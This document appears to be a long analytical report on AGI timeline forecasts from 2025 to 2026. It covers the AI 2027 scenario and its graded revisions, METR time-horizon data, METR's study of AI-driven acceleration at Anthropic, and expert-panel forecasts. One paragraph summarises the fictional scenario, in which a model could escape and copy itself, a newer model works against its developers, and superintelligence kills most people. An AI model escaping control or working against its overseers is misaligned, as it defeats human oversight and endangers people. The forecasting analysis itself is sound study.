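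Forecasts of AGI can work similarly by attracting money for chips, which make models better. The AI Now Institute argues that companies use the promise of AGI in this way, to justify spending that their current products cannot. But the comparison with Moore's law holds only for part of the process. Chip makers broadly knew how to make components smaller, so they could use a target to decide how much to spend and by when. An AI company can buy more compute on schedule, but it cannot be sure that more compute will produce an AI that can do research. AI Now gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s in the hope of general advances in AI, but which failed even by its own standards.

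This may help to explain why Aschenbrenner's forecast of investment did so well. He also bet on the forecast by launching an investment fund alongside the essay. Mint reports that the fund reached about $45 billion before losing 67% of its value in July 2026. Varun puts its return for the year so far at 88.5%, despite the loss. These profits are poor evidence that AGI is near, because chip companies' share prices rise when other investors start to believe in AI, whether or not they are right. The fund can have had only a small effect on construction, because it mostly bought shares from other investors and, even at its peak, was worth less than a month of the industry's 2026 capital spending.

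Belief in a forecast can also delay the event it predicts. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped their scenario would help people steer towards a better future. If governments slowed AI down because of it, the forecast would fail partly because people had believed it.

### The critics' explanation

The AI Now Institute considers a "veneer of inevitability" the most important effect of talk about AGI. It argues that when people assume another company will build AGI if one does not, no one seems responsible for deciding whether to build it. Governments then have an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. The institute says AGI becomes "the argument to end all other arguments", and cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an example. He played down the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change anyway, so AI offers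 the best chance of one.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain how the promise of AGI lasts. Ordinary hype brings a short period of excitement and often ends in disappointment. In "deep hype", promoters promise a transformation of civilisation so distant and vague that nobody can check it now, while attention and investment continue. A broad promise can be revised after a setback, whereas a narrowly defined product, such as a new insulin, has more trouble recovering from failure. Definitions of AGI leave room for such revision. They range from a system that can do any intellectual task to the definition in an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which AI Now describes as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

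The idea of deep hype fits undated promises of AGI better than the forecasts that caused the most excitement in 2025. A forecast of 2027 can soon be checked, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both defined the event they were predicting. The idea would fit them better if they responded to a failed forecast by moving the date and loosening the definition.

In a close reading of Altman's and Amodei's essays of late 2024, Barkett identifies four devices that both use. Each writer denies being a prophet before making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, admits risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his company is indispensable without presenting it as a business. Because rival companies have reasons to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarity at least partly to the position that both occupy. Barkett accepts that the need to reassure investors and regulators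 may also explain some of it, but argues that such essays help to establish who is entitled to speak for the future.

In October 2025 Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that the belief is flexible enough to survive failed predictions and lets its followers feel they have seen a truth that others miss. The title of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and his remark that "barely anyone is pricing all this in" fit that description. But the remark was also reasonable investment advice in 2024, since AI shares rose over the next two years.

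These critics explain why companies would promote AGI, but companies would have the same motives whether AGI was two years away or fifty. The forecasts have to be judged on other evidence. AI Now also makes a technical argument, citing scholars who hold that large models cannot create and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. That claim became much harder to defend in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. As Wiblin points out, all the ingredients were already in the literature, but human mathematicians also tend to work by applying familiar tools to new problems.

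A simpler explanation for the attention is that AI was improving quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from about 40 tests, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Publicity peaked within the next eight months. AI revenue was also rising, and it is difficult to attribute that to essays about AGI. Measured progress therefore explains much of the interest in AGI, but not the choice of 2027, because no score on the index marks the point at which AI can replace a researcher.

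### Whether the question was ever settled

Most AI researchers did not share the premise. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence and put the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 at only 5%. Aschenbrenner thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do that job by 2027. The respondents' answers were inconsistent, however, because they also gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to do every task, including AI research, by the early 2030s.

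In March 2025 the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI) published a survey of nearly five hundred people. AI Now reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, though people have often cited the result as evidence against near dates. A respondent could expect AGI in 2030 from an approach that did not yet exist. Wiblin observes that companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until the returns diminished and then found another, moving from predicting text to learning from human feedback and then to reasoning. If they continue to do so, the early dates could be right even if the 76% are too.

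The writer Eryk Salvaggio asked in Tech Policy Press that month why policymakers act as though AGI is imminent when most researchers do not believe it is. One possible answer is that governments need not wait for a majority. 80,000 Hours compares this to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say is safe. Most passengers would want to get off. This is a good argument for preparing for AGI as insurance, but it cannot justify treating AGI as certain. A government that abandoned its climate policy because AGI would soon solve the problem would be relying on the forecast being right.

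Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known alternative to the near-date view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They thought AI could transform society but expected this to take decades, because companies and institutions have to find uses for each invention, adapt their work to it and satisfy themselves that it is safe. On this view, even a system that met someone's definition of AGI would not immediately change the economy.

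The evidence for this position has been mixed. Patel said in 2025 that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines had predicted. But in the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Agents still did poorly at messy work such as running a café.

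Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had a different objection to the debate. She wrote on her site, *Rising Tide*, that even "long" timelines had become "crazy short" (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, Toner recalled, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing, while people with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty and considered preparation a waste of time. In 2016, one author spent 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

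By 2025, well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun were talking about timelines of roughly ten years, according to Wiblin. Forethought cites Ege Erdil's median of 2045 for automating all remote work as a good example of a long timeline. If preparation takes decades, the old reason for postponing it no longer held even on these longer timelines, and it mattered much less whether forecasts of 2027 were correct.

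One reader replied that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knew in technology circles. According to the reader, a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them, and answered, "not in our lifetimes". The reader admitted that the physicists may not have known the latest AI, but added that technologists might know as little about physics. The surveys partly support this objection, since a 2047 median leaves half the probability on later dates or on never. Toner's point is still sound for policy, because the same forecast gave a substantial chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years.

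### The mood turns

The Metaculus median date for AGI moved 28 months later during 2025. A settled date should not move that much in an ordinary year. The passing of a year without AGI probably explains little of the shift. It would account for roughly four months if forecasters had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025 and about an 8% chance per year around 2031.

Wiblin traces the rest to several disappointments. Models trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, did not become equally good at tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event, as many people had hoped. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking, which companies pay for again with every question. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it to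 a hundred minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that training by trial and error might be a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text, because a model can write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

During the same months, AI kept improving at the faster rate that had begun in 2024. The public regarded GPT-5 as a flop when it appeared in August, but it was on that trend. People had reacted more to the gap between the product and their expectations than to the measured rate of progress.

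The mood reversed again before Wiblin could publish this explanation. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent programmer and OpenAI co-founder, called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In July 2026 Wiblin called his earlier episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published and said that his timeline had shortened by about a year.

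Some of the case for later dates had also weakened. The safety group Redwood Research found that using AI for a task still cost about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks grew longer. The models' reasoning had grown longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

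## April 2025 to November 2026: the AI 2027 scenario, its grades and its revisions

AI 2027, the scenario Vance had read, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses its AI for AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and wrote a new one. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out the events, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

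In the story, the AI agents of 2025 can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while coding agents begin to change how programmers work. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1 with about 200 times as much compute as GPT-4 and uses it to speed up research. In January 2027 it has a stronger model, Agent-2, which it does not release. Its safety team thinks that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself onto other servers if it tried, and China soon steals a copy. OpenBrain has superhuman programmers by March, and AI takes over the rest of the research during the year. When staff find signs that their newest model is working against them, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company continues, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and by 2030 it has killed almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

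The AI 2027 team did not think this exact story was likely. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular way the AI acquires its goals.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, and their medians were later. Lifland confirmed this in the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post, where he put most of the team's modes at around 2027 to 2028. Readers there pointed out that a story built from the likeliest duration of each step will usually run too fast, because a step can take much longer than expected but cannot take less than zero time.

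Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 20% chance of taking three months, 40% of taking six, 25% of taking twelve and 15% of taking twenty-four. An author who gives each step its most likely duration, six months, writes a two-year story. But the chance of finishing all four steps within two years is only 19%, and the median is three years. Lifland answered that the team had set the arrival date directly, at the most likely year, and had written the rest by a mixture of picking likely events and keeping the whole story plausible. The problem therefore applies more to the order and pace of events than to the year in the title.

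### From long tasks to a superhuman coder

Alongside the story, the team published a numerical forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". FutureSearch contributed to the forecast, and its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

The forecast started from a measure that Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every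 seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The AI 2027 team used an 80% success rate instead, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about fifteen minutes.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a doubling time, whether it will change, and how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. The team gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. One reason was that beyond some length, tasks may stop requiring new skills. A person who can manage a four-month project can probably manage an eight-month one, while someone who can only follow one-minute instructions may be unable to do a two-minute job. Another reason was that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate would never reach.

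If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. With a first doubling of four months, any number of doublings takes less than forty months, so under this assumption the horizon becomes infinite at forty months.

An AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks could still fall short of being a superhuman coder. The tasks have clear goals, and a computer can usually score the result. Engineers at AI companies work in enormous codebases, on several projects at once, and may wait weeks to learn whether something worked. The team built another version of the forecast, which estimated when AI would master a demanding set of research-engineering tests and then added time for each gap between those tests and real work, including the need to be fast and cheap. Nobody had measured most of these gaps, so the forecasters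 estimated them by judgement.

### A curve that ignored its starting point

The most thorough technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal objected that the team had offered little evidence for the accelerating curve and that the curve, when extended backwards, did not fit METR's past measurements well. The graph that the team had circulated also showed a different curve from the one in its model. Several curves could fit the existing measurements about equally well but give very different dates.

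Titotal also found that the accelerating version gave nearly the same date even if the starting horizon was absurdly short. The formula above shows why. Going from fifteen minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 13 doublings, which is 52 months at a constant four months each and 30 months with accelerating doublings. If AI could at first manage only tasks of about a second, about a thousandth as long, it would need ten more doublings. These would add 40 months to the constant version but less than seven to the accelerating one. The accelerating version's date therefore depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and rather little on METR's measurements.

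Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has since acknowledged the error in the graph. By early 2026 the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, so the forecast could look accurate or much too fast depending on which curve was used.

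The team later replaced the whole model. In August 2026 it said that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear what finite horizon, if any, would be long enough for AI to take over coding, and because people strongly disagreed about how much the doublings would speed up. These are close to titotal's complaints. The new model gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and also uses AI companies' revenue.

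The idea of acceleration has held up better than the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to part of the data for four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and one new method could raise the growth rate once without making every later doubling faster than the last.

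FutureSearch's forecasters expected a superhuman coder in about 2032, later than the AI 2027 team did, mainly because they thought research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial priorities and government intervention would cause delays. In April 2026 they moved their estimate one year earlier, to 2031. They still expected these factors to slow development, but doubted that the effect would be as large as they had first thought.

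### Twenty months at different rates

The extrapolated horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon is one hour in March 2025 and doubles every T months, it is 2^(t/T) hours after t months. By November 2026, twenty months later, it would be about 7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 32 hours with a four-month doubling time.

The table adds a middle rate and a version in which the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A working month is 167 hours.

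| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | June 2029 | July 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 12 hours | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 96 hours | December 2026 | June 2027 |

The seven-month and four-month forecasts differ by a factor of about four after twenty months and would differ by a factor of about twenty after forty. Their dates for a working year are more than two years apart, although both rates were reasonable readings of the data in March 2025.

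In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Growing from one hour to 27 in twenty months requires a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the faster of the two constant rates was much closer. Continuing the seven-month trend, which was based on six years of data starting in 2019, would have given about a quarter of the reported figure.

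But METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 (METR, 2026). For November it added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some change was necessary because the older tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models, but it makes figures from different years hard to compare.

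The newsletter Understanding AI lists earlier horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between the last two, the horizon doubled every three months. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from the 12 hours of February to the 27 hours of November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but this apparent slowdown probably comes mostly from combining results on different sets of tasks.

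METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR had averaged only the times of people who succeeded, and had to guess the times for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But differences between the people METR timed could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour horizon, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At a four-month doubling time, this error equals less than five months of progress, so it matters for describing today's AI but rather little for forecasting. The growth rate itself could be biased if METR gave the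 harder tasks to better programmers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical programmer.

The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software jobs that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked jobs and three to five hours on the randomly chosen ones.

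Redwood thought in spring 2026 that the gap with everyday company work was not growing quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that it is, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the horizon at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest. Five months at one company is a short record, but the original forecast lacked this kind of evidence, which is relevant because the scenario is about what AI does inside a company, not about test scores.

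In METR's newest tasks, staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate and judging whether an argument works are a large part of research, so a forecaster can accept every point on METR's graph and still be unsure when AI will be able to run a research project.

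### How the scenario was graded

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. For instance, if something predicted to take four months took five, it progressed at 80% of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the results. The OSWorld figures come from *Checking in on AI-2027*.

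| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 65% by August 2025 | 62% in late September and 70% in early October, on a corrected version of the test |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
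| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged the scores within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, or roughly 65%. If they had averaged the 15 predictions individually, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered a weaker indicator of how capable AI was. That choice was reasonable, but even if every score is accepted, the grade varies by about twenty percentage points depending on how the scores are combined.

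Kokotajlo and Lifland then used the grade to make a new forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This method assumes that events will follow the same path as the story at a different speed, and a good grade for 2025 can't show that they will. As with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, the disputed part is what happens once AI does the research.

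In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* had judged progress more favourably, putting it weeks rather than months behind the story. But the story had begun only four or five months earlier, so a one-month delay meant progress was about 20% slower than predicted. At that rate, events set in January 2027 would slip to about June. One reader also complained that the best bug-fixing score in the post came from letting a model make many attempts in parallel, which improves results but costs more.

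The newsletter Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection, that the most important measure, how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been when the scenario was published. By the end of 2025, it had reached roughly the level they had originally thought it started from. Kokotajlo said it had grown at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair defence of the rate, but progress was still well behind the scenario on the measure that drives its plot.

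The team raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026, and in August put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined. AI companies' revenue was by then ahead of the scenario. But the team had also dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but part of the improvement came from this change in what the team graded. The August review also listed clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario's worst numerical error was its prediction of public attention to AI.

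A tracker run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's team follows 53 of its predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as too early to test. This means 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Leaving out those that were emerging or too early to test raises the share to 27 of 31 (87%). AI agents collect the tracker's evidence, and its owner approves each change of status.

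The owner noticed that predictions about ability were mostly late, while some about security and politics were early. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that emerged as a side effect of training in coding and reasoning. The scenario contains something very similar. FutureSearch found other parallels but judged some of them more generously. In the story, the government sidelines individual researchers who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the US defence secretary labelled all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about how the military could use its models, and a judge blocked the order. In both cases the government punishes concern about safety, but a reader could hardly have predicted the dispute from the story.

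### The authors' own dates

The authors changed their forecasts several times after publication. The table gives their median forecasts, except in the last row, where they wrote only that the event would "likely" occur in 2027. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than do without it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder standard, because the company would have to prefer it to its entire research staff.

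| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo said the forecasts moved later in 2025 because of better timeline models and slightly slower progress than expected. According to FutureSearch, they moved earlier again in April 2026 mainly because METR's measured horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and because new coding agents, especially Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the extrapolation above, that change in doubling time brings a horizon of one working year forward by 17 months, close to the roughly 18 months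 by which the two men moved their dates. Their model was more complicated, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that a modest change in one measured rate could explain most of the revision.

The meaning of the dates also changed. Until August 2026, some team members were forecasting what would actually happen, while others were forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. The team then decided that all its forecasts would assume development as fast as technically possible. Accounting for the chance of a slowdown makes the expected date for such AI later than these forecasts.

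### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

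Their main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores on it had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow start, or its models may have been less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

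METR was confident that the acceleration did not come simply from the company increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive on average. That figure came from informal polls, and people are often poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

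Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would risk showing competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

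Toby Ord read the published scores differently, and got an acceleration of 1.4 after allowing for a single jump in ability with Claude Mythos. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to produce such a jump. Todd had warned in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, against inferring a trend from the same model. By November, METR had scores for three newer internal models, which makes a one-off jump less likely to explain everything. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that readers could see. This may be true, but readers would then have to give the most weight to evidence they can't examine.

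Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. The simplest way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 with METR's outer values and 1.3 with Ord's figure.

The team considered a speed-up of 1.7 to be five months ahead of the scenario, even though the scenario has AI speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure covers all progress, including what comes from additional compute. If algorithms and compute each contributed half of the progress, making algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast would speed up the total only 1.45 times. Progress on this measure had been behind the scenario in February, but by the team's calculation it was ahead in November.

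The team combined several methods to get its new dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth doing, gave the second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The team also kept only the simulated futures from its existing computer model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this made the recent growth less steep.

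### Responding to evidence or following it

A forecaster who keeps the same date through two years of surprises is probably ignoring them, so changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. The AI 2027 team published its numbers, graded itself severely, explained each revision and admitted when its model had failed, which are things other forecasters avoid. It also revised its forecast in both directions, as one would expect from people who follow the evidence rather than defend a fixed conclusion.

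The forecasts moved later after a disappointing year, earlier after an impressive AI model, and much earlier after one report. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad to have put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than the original forecasting model's date of December 2028, because 2030 now looked more accurate. He wanted to allow for unknown mistakes in the new model too. Less than three months later, he thought AI would likely surpass the company's entire research staff in 2027. If the November forecast is right, the revisions of 2025 went the wrong way; otherwise, the team has overreacted to a figure with a very wide margin of error.

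The forecasts are unstable partly because of what they model. When a quantity grows exponentially and also speeds up its own growth, a small change in the rate moves the forecast date by years, as the extrapolation showed. Any honest forecaster using such a model will revise often. Because the median shifts so easily, the spread around it is more informative.

How much one report should change a forecast depends on how likely the report was to be wrong. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that month. The other numbers in this example are invented. If METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it was real and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake, the report would raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 17%. If the chance of a mistake was 2%, the probability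 would rise to 51%. Most of the evidence that would help outsiders choose between these cases is in the redacted pages.

The calculation also assumes that the simulated futures behind the February 2027 date, only 4% of the model's total, deserved to be taken seriously. The team instead concluded that its model had been wrong and began looking for the reason. That is a sensible response to a large surprise, but it leaves less reason to trust dates from an adjusted version of the same model. The simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, do not have this weakness.

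In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asked why forecasters had been so sensitive to a single report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. In February Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The word "likely" in their November forecast is compatible with that guess, and the range of METR's estimate does not justify a stronger one.

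## August 2025 to December 2026: experts, superforecasters and executives scored against events

AI 2027 came from a small team that expected fast progress, so how its predictions scored cannot show whether forecasters in general overestimated or underestimated the pace of progress. Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly once a month since June 2025. The institute recruited 339 experts whom a government might consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public answer the same questions.

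Panellists usually give a median and a range and write down their reasons, so readers can later check the arguments as well as the numbers. In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel, compared many of its forecasts with events. The table shows some of the questions that all three groups answered. FrontierMath contains hundreds of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve.

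| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Close to the experts | 27% | About 40% |
| The same, end of 2027 | 55% | Close to the experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| The same, end of 2030 | 75% | Close to the experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
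| Year when the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% | Open |

### How far off the panel was

The best FrontierMath score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts in the summer of 2025. The end-of-year result was higher than the typical expert expected but still within the forecast range, because the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41%. The 2026 result was much further above expectations. The median expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years early.

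Extrapolating from the recent pace would also have given too low a forecast. The score rose by 21 points between April and December 2025, and a straight-line projection from there gives about 61% by mid-September 2026. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow at a steady rate, and projecting along that curve gives about 65%. Faster progress in 2026 accounts for the rest of the gap.

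Todd also expected too little, although he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He explains that nobody knew then whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. (Todd writes that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The panel's question covered only 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he probably meant 2025.)

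The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

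The size of this miss is uncertain, though. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems in the section. A model with a true success rate from about 15% to 58% could plausibly get that result, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. Even the bottom of that range is above the experts' forecast for 2026, but the result doesn't show that AI was exactly five years ahead of schedule.

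The experts' time-horizon forecasts suggest that they expected METR's older trend, a doubling about every seven months. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and at that rate it would reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

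The experts' date for an eight-hour horizon is harder to explain. Their median forecasts were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which implies little more than one doubling in at least three years. The two medians may come from different people, but the typical expert seems to have expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027.

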